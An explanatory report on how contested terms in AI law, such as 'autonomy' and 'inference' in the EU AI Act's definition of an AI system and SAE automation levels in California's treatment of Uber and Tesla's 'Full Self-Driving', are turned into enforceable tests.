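# How regulators turn contested scientific concepts in AI law into enforceable tests

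## From a word in a statute to a test that can be enforced

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties and penalties to certain systems and practices, which they identify with terms such as "autonomy", "general purpose", "systemic risk", "emotion recognition" and "deception". Scientists were arguing over most of these terms long before legislators adopted them. A term in a law is a contested concept if the relevant experts disagree about what it means or how to measure it. The company that wants to know its duties, the authority that may fine it, and sometimes a judge must still decide whether a given product falls under the term. To do so, they have to operationalise the concept, which means turning it into something people can observe or measure.

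Experts disagree in different ways. Psychologists dispute whether a face reliably shows an emotion. Most computer scientists would accept that some AI models are more general than others, but they have no common unit for generality. Sometimes two professions use one word for two things, as with "risk". Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, comes from a family of standards in which risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered whether companies could use the ISO standard to meet one of the Act's duties and decided they could not, partly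 because the two texts use different concepts of risk.

### Why the word stays open

Lawmakers are often short of time. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Lawmakers also have to compromise, and negotiators who cannot agree on a boundary can often agree on a word, since each side may hope that a regulator will later read it their way.

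Another concern is that a precise text will become outdated. In 2026 EU legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The recitals (the explanatory part of an EU law) to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list the body parts in question, and that list is unlikely to need updating. For the safeguards that a general image generator needs, the same recitals only give examples of what a provider could use, such as content filters and training the model to refuse. The test is whether the safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so what counts as adequate can change as filtering software does.

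Writing a definition does not always help. The 2024 Act defined "safety component", a term that decides whether many products count as high-risk. Two years later the European Parliament and Council conceded that the definition was not clear enough for companies to apply, and rewrote it. A component now fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for convenience or efficiency. The legislators kept a second criterion, which covers any component whose failure endangers people, so a lift controller could still qualify even if its maker describes it as a convenience feature.

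Lawyers have standard methods for interpreting an unclear term. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the usual ones: considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. These methods help to choose between readings, but they do not produce a measurement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them, must still reach a decision. Under the 2026 amendments, it must end a case against one of those systems by either finding a breach or closing the case. It can avoid settling what the term means only by accepting a company's promise to change its conduct, making the promise binding and declaring the matter finished, which leaves the meaning unresolved.

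### What a test can look like

Suppose that a parliament requires a licence for any "highly persuasive" chatbot and defines neither word.

The regulator could set a numerical threshold, such as requiring a licence for any chatbot whose average conversation lasts more than twenty minutes. Conversation length is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a concept that is hard to measure. EU law similarly uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. A numerical threshold is easy to check, and everyone who applies it reaches the same result, though that result may be wrong.

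A rebuttable presumption is less strict. A chatbot above the twenty-minute threshold counts as highly persuasive unless the company proves otherwise. The regulator can act before the science is settled, and the company pays for any experiment needed to rebut the presumption.

The regulator could instead publish a list of examples, stating that fundraising and debt-collection chatbots need a licence but a railway timetable assistant does not. Anyone whose system is on the list would know at once whether they need a licence, while everyone else would have to argue by analogy with the examples.

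Under a reasonable-person standard, a judge would decide whether an ordinary user talking to this chatbot would be likely to agree to something they would otherwise refuse. The standard covers products that nobody foresaw. But two judges may decide differently, and the company may learn the result only after it has launched the chatbot.

Engineers could also write a technical standard with a procedure that any laboratory can repeat. For example, five hundred volunteers might rate a policy before and after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot, which would count as highly persuasive if the average rating moved by more than five points on a 100-point scale. This comes much closer to measuring persuasion than a stopwatch does. But agreeing on a standard takes time, and engineers have no special authority to choose the five-point threshold, because that means deciding how much persuasion society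 will accept.

Finally, the parliament could leave the standard to the companies. Each would publish its own definition of "highly persuasive", its measurement method and its safeguards, and the regulator would punish departures from the published document. California's frontier AI law relies on documents of this kind. The people who know the product best would write the test, but they could choose a standard they already meet.

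### Whether the test measures the concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept, correlates only weakly with measures of different concepts, and predicts what the concept should predict.

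The twenty-minute rule does badly on all counts. It would require a licence for a patient mathematics tutor but not for a chatbot that sells unnecessary insurance in three minutes. These errors are easy to see in this invented case because most readers share a rough idea of persuasion. When a concept is contested, experts may not agree on which systems have the property, and then there is no agreed set of cases to test the measure against.

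People also change their behavior once their duties depend on a measure. The insurance seller doesn't need to do anything, and a company above the line can end each conversation after nineteen minutes and open a new one. This loophole lets the company stay outside the test while still doing what the law was meant to regulate. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Conversation length may well have been correlated with persuasion when no one had a reason to shorten conversations. Adaptation is harmless, even welcome, when it reduces persuasion as well as conversation length, as it would if the company made its chatbot less pushy.

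A test can go wrong even if no one games it. If chatbots become able to persuade people faster, the twenty-minute rule will cover fewer persuasive chatbots each year, even though its wording stays the same. This is one form of drift, a change in what a term covers. Drift also occurs when officials write guidance that is narrower or wider than the statute, or when companies settle on their own interpretation.

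### Which text prevails

The texts that can contain a test differ greatly in legal weight, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest. Delegated acts are part of EU law, and agency rules, as the term is used here, are part of American law, so those two rows are roughly equal in weight.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Settles what the statute means; every text below must give way | The losing party, where an appeal exists; legislators can amend the statute for the future |
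| Statute | Binds everyone in its scope | In the EU, member states and EU institutions directly, companies mostly through a national court; in the US, anyone with standing who argues that it is unconstitutional |
| Delegated act | Binding; the Commission supplements or amends lesser parts of a statute | Parliament or the Council can block it; afterwards the EU courts can annul it |
| Agency rule | Binding, if the agency stays within the powers that the statute gave it | People and companies that the rule harms, in court |
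| Harmonised standard | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance | Member states and Parliament, by formal objection to the Commission |
| Commission guidelines | Do not bind courts | As a rule nobody directly; a company disputes the reading in its own case |
| Code of practice | Voluntary, with no presumption of compliance | A company can decline to sign and show compliance in another way |

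The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object to a delegated act under the AI Act, and can extend that by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that federal judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and can no longer defer to the agency's interpretation. State agencies answer to state courts under state law.

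Harmonised standards are unusual among the entries in the table because private bodies write them, at the European Commission's request, yet they have legal effects. The Commission dates those effects from the day it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal duties, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that such standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. If Parliament or a member state objects to a standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. These procedures may change, since the Commission has proposed to replace the 2012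 regulation behind them. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

The Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means because the EU treaties give it the task of interpreting EU law, so that a regulation means the same thing in all twenty-seven member states. A national judge who doubts what a term means can refer the question to the Court, and a national court whose decisions cannot be appealed normally must. Companies fined by the AI Office can challenge the fine directly in the EU courts. Under the amended Act, those courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on an AI system's operator. When the AI Office wants to search a company's office, national judges may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the EU courts may rule on whether the inspection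 decision was lawful. Commission guidelines on a contested term are therefore best read as the enforcer's view of the law, and a company that follows them can still lose in court.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters. Its rules for AI systems apply to a product only if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is built around autonomy and inference. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next and carry the most extensive duties. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a surgical robot, or because it has an intended use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams.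 Systems at the third level have transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate the rest.

Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or model and places it on the market. The deployer, who uses a system professionally, has fewer. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and classifies them by capability rather than use.

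Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. According to the text from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May given by Parliament's research service cannot be right. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July.

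| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins, including against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on sexual images without consent and child abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
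| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

The high-risk rules thus apply sixteen months late for Annex III and a year late for Annex I. The delay also exempts more systems, because the Act mostly exempts those on the market before the relevant date. If a provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a model by then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

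### The missing standards

The European Parliament and Council cited delays to harmonised standards as one reason for the postponement. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too.

The first standard, EN 18286, took effect only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its own work. As of October 2026, the other standards in the request, which must define words such as "accuracy", "robustness" and "human oversight", were still in development.

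Under the European Commission's checklist for drafts, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. These requirements are hard to meet for a property on which specialists disagree, though the Commission has not blamed the delay on scientific disagreement. When its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they complained mainly about the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

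The committee's membership also matters if its members in effect decide what the law's words mean. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory said that large technology companies dominated the work. Citing the committee's own survey, the Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also said that it had no access to the experts' affiliations beyond the national body that appointed each of them, which makes the survey hard to check. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which the Ombudsman published two days later, called for more openness.

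The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the committee has finished the standards.

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's researchers note. It pointed providers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity, so a company that follows it fully may still have to argue with the AI Office over what the Act requires.

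## "Autonomy" and "inference" in the EU definition of an AI system

Most of the AI Act's rules depend on its definition of an AI system, though it defines general-purpose models separately. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has stated or implied objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

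### Where the wording came from

The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI by method, using an annex that listed machine learning alongside general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics objected mainly that this would cover much conventional software, as Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) recount in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* A later Council compromise draft dropped the annex and described the techniques in two recitals. It named logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, as a kind of machine learning. The final Act does not mention logistic regression.

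The final wording comes almost word for word from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. "Varying levels of autonomy" dates from the OECD's 2019 definition, and the OECD added "infers" and adaptiveness when it revised the definition in November 2023. The revised OECD text mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ. EU legislators moved them into the main clause, where they look like conditions that a system has to meet. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of definitions, finds versions of the OECD's autonomy phrase in South Korea's AI law, a Chinese national standard and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

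### Six elements that exclude little

The Act requires the European Commission to explain the definition in Article 3(1). Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) split the definition into seven elements: a machine base, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment.

Four of these elements exclude almost nothing. "Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum and biological computers. Objectives may be explicit or implicit, so any goal qualifies. The list of outputs only gives examples, and the outputs need only be capable of influencing something, even something as intangible as a data flow. Villalobos-Quesada (2026), in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, points out that a rule-based spell checker, a tax calculator and an appointment scheduler would meet all four.

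Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission concludes that only systems working under full manual control fail this test. A program still qualifies if someone has to type in every input, provided that it then produces the output by itself. *Guidance on "AI systems"*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, objects that most software runs by itself once written, and gives Microsoft Word as an example. Article 3(1) refers to "levels" of autonomy but does not provide a scale like the numbered levels used for driving automation. The Commission adds "reasonable" to the recital's wording by asking for "some reasonable degree" of independence, but does not explain what the minimum is.

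Computer scientists use a stricter concept of autonomy. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perception and learning instead of knowledge supplied by its designer. Poretschkin and Naeven note that this definition would exclude many systems, but would make autonomy nearly the same as inference. If autonomy instead means automation, which is closer to the Act's wording, it cannot separate AI from ordinary software. The Commission gives some support to both readings. It describes an autonomous output as one that no human has controlled manually or "explicitly and exactly specified", which might exclude programs made entirely of human-written rules. But it also gives an expert system as an example of autonomy, and some expert systems consist entirely of such rules.

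Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use. The Commission treats it as optional because the definition uses the word "may", so a model that stopped learning before it went on sale can still be an AI system. Linklaters asked whether adaptiveness at least counts as evidence that something is AI, but the guidelines contain no answer.

That leaves inference, which the Commission calls an indispensable condition.

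### What the Commission counts as inference

"Inference" has several technical meanings. Statisticians use it to mean drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Machine-learning engineers use it to mean running a trained model on a new input. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, defines it as reasoning from known premises to conclusions.

Under Recital 12, inference includes both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission emphasises the second part. Article 3(1) covers systems that infer *how to* generate outputs, and the Commission reads those words as referring to the phase in which developers build the system. A spam filter that learned from emails labelled by people therefore qualifies, even if it never changes after installation.

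Two families of technique count as enabling inference. The first is all machine learning, from spam filters to robot arms that learn to grasp by trial and error. The second is what the Act calls logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which human experts encode facts and rules and the system draws conclusions from them, as early medical diagnosis programs did.

The second family is hard to reconcile with another part of recital 12, which states that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission does not adopt one possible distinction, that an expert system chains rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, whereas a tax calculator only carries out its instructions. It lists sorting and searching among the operations that knowledge-based AI may use, and elsewhere mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without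 explaining what makes them non-AI.

The guidelines also describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition.

| Excluded group | The Commission's examples | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database query for last month's buyers of a product; a sales dashboard; a survey average | Follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
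| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up the simulation of clouds in weather forecasts; allocation of satellite bandwidth | Improves computation and does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way" |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and rates positions by a preset formula | Applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
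| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average; predicting a share price as its historical mean | A "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve the same performance |

The first and third groups contain programs that learn nothing from data. The chess program still fits somewhat awkwardly, because it works by search, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference.

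Excluding the other two groups is stranger, since both can involve machine learning. The Commission concedes that the optimisation systems "have the capacity to infer" and that simple predictors may technically rely on machine learning. It excludes them anyway because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This comes close to requiring adaptiveness, which the same guidelines describe as optional.

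### One credit score, built in different ways

The Act lists the scoring of loan applicants as a high-risk use, and the law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems specifically mention scoring for consumer loans and mortgages. A bank's scoring tool falls under the high-risk rules only if it is an AI system, and the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat that not every automated decision-making system is one.

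Many banks use logistic regression. The model calculates the probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of late payments. People choose the form of the equation, and a computer finds the weights (each w, and the constant b) that best fit the records of past borrowers. The bank then usually converts the result into a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

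Poretschkin and Naeven built two such scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind. For one, they chose the variables and the income brackets by hand, so the data determined only the weights. A borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late gains 8 points, a borrower with one loses 14, and a borrower with two or more loses 29. Every 20 points double the estimated odds of repayment, so a borrower with no such late payments has about 3.6 times the odds of a borrower with two, all else being equal. For the other scorecard, an algorithm set the brackets and a second procedure selected the variables.

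If an experienced credit manager had written the first table from personal judgement, without any data, every applicant would get the same score. But recital 12 puts the manager's table outside the definition, because the computer only applies rules that a person made. A neural network trained on the same loans would clearly be inside it, and the guidelines resolve both of these cases.

To place the cases in between, Poretschkin and Naeven graded inference by how much the data shape the path from input to output:

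- At level 0 the data shape nothing, as with the manager's table.
- At level 1 they set the numbers in a fixed formula, as in the hand-built scorecard.
- At level 2 they also select among options that people defined in advance, such as which variables to use.
- At level 3 they construct the structure itself, as when the algorithm drew the income brackets.
- At level 4, the level of neural networks, the system also learns its own way of representing the inputs.

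Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that level 0 is outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 are inside. One sentence in the guidelines prevented them from classifying levels 1 and 2.

In that sentence the Commission excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The sentence could mean that regression is too simple to be AI, which would exempt the hand-built scorecard. It could also mean only that a tool for computing regressions faster is not AI, which would leave open whether a regression that a bank uses to judge people is AI. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the second meaning is more likely, and the grammar supports it. Under either reading, the sentence wrongly calls regression an optimisation method. Statisticians use optimisation to fit a regression, much as engineers use it to train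 a neural network.

The exclusion for simple prediction doesn't settle the matter, because the Commission's examples mostly predict an average and the Commission never says whether regression is a "basic statistical learning rule". Measuring performance wouldn't help much either, because the two scorecards perform almost equally well even though they are two levels apart. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard ranked them correctly 85.2% of the time and the hand-built one 85.0%. On a measure better suited to rare events, the automated scorecard was slightly further ahead, at 0.374 against 0.360.

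Villalobos-Quesada met the same difficulty in medicine with SPIDeRR, a logistic-regression model that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from a questionnaire. As with the hand-built scorecard, researchers chose the questions and derived the weights from data. Developing the model involved some inference, but using it involves very little, and it matches none of the excluded examples. Villalobos-Quesada reached no firm conclusion on whether it is an AI system.

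A bank could try to exploit the boundary by fitting a regression, copying the resulting points into an ordinary program and describing the program as fixed rules. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) warns of this kind of regulatory arbitrage and discusses COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. The attempt should fail under the wording of recital 12, because people did not "solely" define rules that were derived from a dataset. But an inspector could not distinguish the finished program from the credit manager's table without the development records. Poretschkin and Naeven also found that the amount of later human editing matters. A scorecard stays at level 3 if an analyst merges two similar income brackets, but redrawing all the brackets by hand removes the algorithm's contribution.

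### The critics and the Commission's defence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, responded within days of publication. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression is covered whenever it helps make decisions about people, for example about their welfare benefits. ICCL relies on the Commission's contrast between making a computation more efficient and adjusting a decision-making model. This is a little strained, because a regression with frozen weights adjusts nothing once in use. The argument works only if "adjusting" includes the original fitting.

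ICCL's second objection is harder to answer. According to recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". Yet the Commission describes systems that can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which the recital seems to rule out.

The Commission also suggests that long-established use may indicate basic data processing. ICCL calls this bizarre, since the age of a method has no bearing on whether it infers. A test based on age would also change what the definition covers over time, because today's neural networks will eventually be long established too.

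Linklaters found the exclusion of optimisation odd because many AI tools do little except optimise. The firm also noted that the weather example depends on what the software is for rather than how it works. It would have preferred a presumption that, for the time being, only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. This would be simpler to apply, but it would exclude the logic-based systems that recital 12 expressly includes, and someone would still have to decide whether logistic regression is machine learning.

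Linklaters doubted that the uncertainty matters much in practice, because the Act's heavy duties attach to only a few uses, and technology sophisticated enough for those uses will often be AI under any reading of the definition. Credit scoring is an exception, since it is listed as high-risk but lenders often do it with simple statistics. Meinel and colleagues argue more broadly that technically simple software can produce high-risk outcomes. They would judge a system by how limited people's control over it is, instead of by how complex its technique is.

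Villalobos-Quesada adds that the Commission never explains how the seven elements combine. Article 3(1) joins them with "and", but it is unclear whether a system that infers with hardly any autonomy meets the definition. Some organisations respond by treating simple statistical tools as AI to be safe, which a Dutch non-governmental organisation has recommended. National authorities may also reach different answers, and the Netherlands has already published its own guidance.

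In its guidelines, the European Commission says the definition of an AI system "should not be applied mechanically", because AI systems vary widely and recital 12 calls for flexibility as the technology develops. It says assessors should look at the architecture and function of each system. The Commission adds that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, so a broad definition has little effect on most companies.

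This is a good reason not to publish a closed list, and the trouble over the 2021 annex supports it. It is a weaker reason for leaving logistic regression unresolved, since the method is decades old and the credit industry asked about it during the consultation. A case-by-case approach also works best when authorities publish their cases, and there have been none so far.

### Whether the exclusions narrow the Act

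The Commission's exclusion for basic data processing mostly restates recital 12. Its exclusions for optimisation and simple prediction go further and, read literally, narrow the statute. Article 3(1) sets no minimum level of performance and makes no exception for old methods, and recital 12 names machine learning as a technique that enables inference, without limiting this to advanced forms of machine learning. The Commission's best textual support is the recital's instruction to distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems". That instruction can help interpret "infers", but it hardly justifies excluding systems that the Commission agrees do infer.

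The exclusion covers "all" systems whose performance a basic rule could match, not just examples like an average temperature, which few people would want to regulate. A lender could also use a simple mean to refuse loans, such as the average default rate in each applicant's postcode. If regression were excluded too, the high-risk category for credit scoring would no longer cover many of the scorecards that lenders use, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. The narrower reading, that the Commission excluded only tools that speed up regression, avoids this result and fits the statute better.

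### No revision and no ruling so far

SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) reported that the Commission, on publishing the guidelines, said it would update them in light of experience. The Commission formally adopted them on 29 July 2025 without changing the passages ICCL had quoted. Its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems still refer readers to the July 2025 text. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they did not change Article 3(1), although they rewrote the definition of "safety component" later in the same article.

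As of December 2026, no known decision by a court, a data protection authority or a national AI authority has applied Article 3(1) to a disputed system. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two Bulgarian references as the first cases before the EU courts to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both centre on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. One, C-806/24, arose from a consumer's unpaid contract charges.

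The other case, C-245/25, is pending and could still lead the Court of Justice to interpret the definition. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), it concerns two insurers and an expert's report prepared with software that simulates a road accident from data entered by hand. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reports that the Bulgarian court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system. That wording includes programs that generate automated outcomes without being AI systems, and such programs cannot be high-risk AI systems. If the software only applies formulas from mechanics that engineers wrote into it, the Court could answer the question under Article 3(1) alone.

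## "Autonomous" driving and the Tesla case in California

Carmakers and their regulators have a numbered scale of automation, which the AI Act lacks. *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. California requires a permit for level 3 and above, and Tesla has avoided needing one for its "Full Self-Driving" product by classing it as level 2.

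### Who has to watch the road

SAE's levels divide the "dynamic driving task" between the driver and the system. The task covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to events, but not planning the trip. The levels also specify whether the driver or the system performs the "fallback", which means taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

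| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
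| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

A level 4 system works only under certain conditions, such as on one city's streets, while a level 5 system could drive anywhere a person can.

At level 2, the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes, which SAE International counted as part of driving in a 2017 presentation. At level 3, the driver may look away and has to take over only when the system signals. The two levels can look the same to a bystander, because in both cases the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself.

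SAE International assigns a level according to the role the system's design gives the human, not how well the system performs. A level 2 system that goes a year without a mistake is still level 2, so an outsider cannot determine the level just by testing the car. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which set out a method for classifying features, concluded that anyone using the method would need the manufacturer's own description of how to use the feature properly.

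The US Department of Transportation accepted this in 2016. Under its policy, manufacturers decide the automation level of their own vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, reviews the choice and tells them if it disagrees.

### Uber's test cars

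California's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses carmakers and dealers, writes the detailed rules. In September 2016, the DMV's draft *Express Terms* (2016) tied the statute to SAE's levels 3 to 5 and excluded driver-assistance systems, and later rules kept that boundary.

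A company whose vehicles meet California's definition of "autonomous" needs a permit before testing them on public roads. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) required the manufacturer to conduct the testing itself, use drivers who were its employees, contractors or designees, and certify to the DMV that each driver was competent.

The statutory definition fits prototypes badly. A company tests a prototype with a person at the wheel because the car cannot yet drive safely without one, so the company can argue that the car lacks the capability the definition requires. Uber made this argument in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It said its cars needed constant monitoring and so were no more "autonomous" than a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations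 of all sixteen cars within a week. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, then obtained a California permit the following March.

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, had criticised Uber at the time and returned to the argument in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022). The legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, and those rules would apply to nothing if the driver's presence meant that a vehicle was not autonomous. Smith resolves this by reading "capability" as the ability to drive, whether or not the system can do so safely, much as some children can drive a car.

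In 2016 Smith did not think the same reasoning clearly applied to Tesla. Uber called its cars self-driving and had them on the road to develop the technology. Tesla did not call Autopilot self-driving, and its customers were mostly driving to get somewhere.

### How Tesla classed "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla had started selling an add-on called "Full Self-Driving Capability", or FSD, that same year. In late 2020 it began letting a small group try a test version on city streets, and it wrote to the DMV about what the software could not do. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla listed road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather among the things the software could not recognise or respond to. In a second letter, Tesla said FSD would still be a level 2 feature after its full release.

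Records released by the California DMV (2021) include an official's notes of a March 2021 call with Tesla. The pilot then had 824 cars, 71 of them with drivers who did not work for Tesla, and participants had driven over 153,000 miles. The officials asked about public messages from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the cars would reach level 5 by the end of the year. CJ Moore, speaking for the company's engineers, replied that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at level 2. Moving to a higher level would require that drivers intervene only about once every one or two million miles.

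J3016 contains no such threshold. Moore was describing how reliable the system had to be before Tesla would let drivers stop watching. That is a sensible engineering criterion, but it lets the company decide when its product becomes autonomous for legal purposes. The DMV accepted this in April 2021, when it wrote to Tesla that FSD's city-streets feature was "currently" level 2 and recorded Tesla's promise to seek permits if it developed features "characterized as SAE level 3 or higher".

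Smith answered that a system can have both a functional level, which is what the developer thinks it can do now, and an aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally a driver-assistance system, but its name showed that Tesla had a different goal, and the label "beta" showed that Tesla was still testing it. Tesla also told participants to keep their hands on the wheel because the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time", an instruction close to the statute's description of a test driver's job.

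The standard gave Smith some support. The 2021 edition of J3016 says "it is incorrect to classify" a feature as driver assistance simply because a human has to supervise it during road tests. But the DMV's rules referred to an older edition without that sentence. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had advised the DMV, also told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla had made clear that its "design intent" was autonomous driving (*The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets*, 2022).

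Tesla's statements conflicted. It told the DMV in letters that even the finished product would be level 2. It told buyers on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A car designed to do that is at least level 4 on SAE's scale.

### The missing data

Companies with permits, such as Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, used trained test drivers and reported every crash to the DMV. They also reported "disengagements", when the system failed or a person had to intervene. If the DMV had classed Tesla's cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). The public could have read the crash and disengagement reports.

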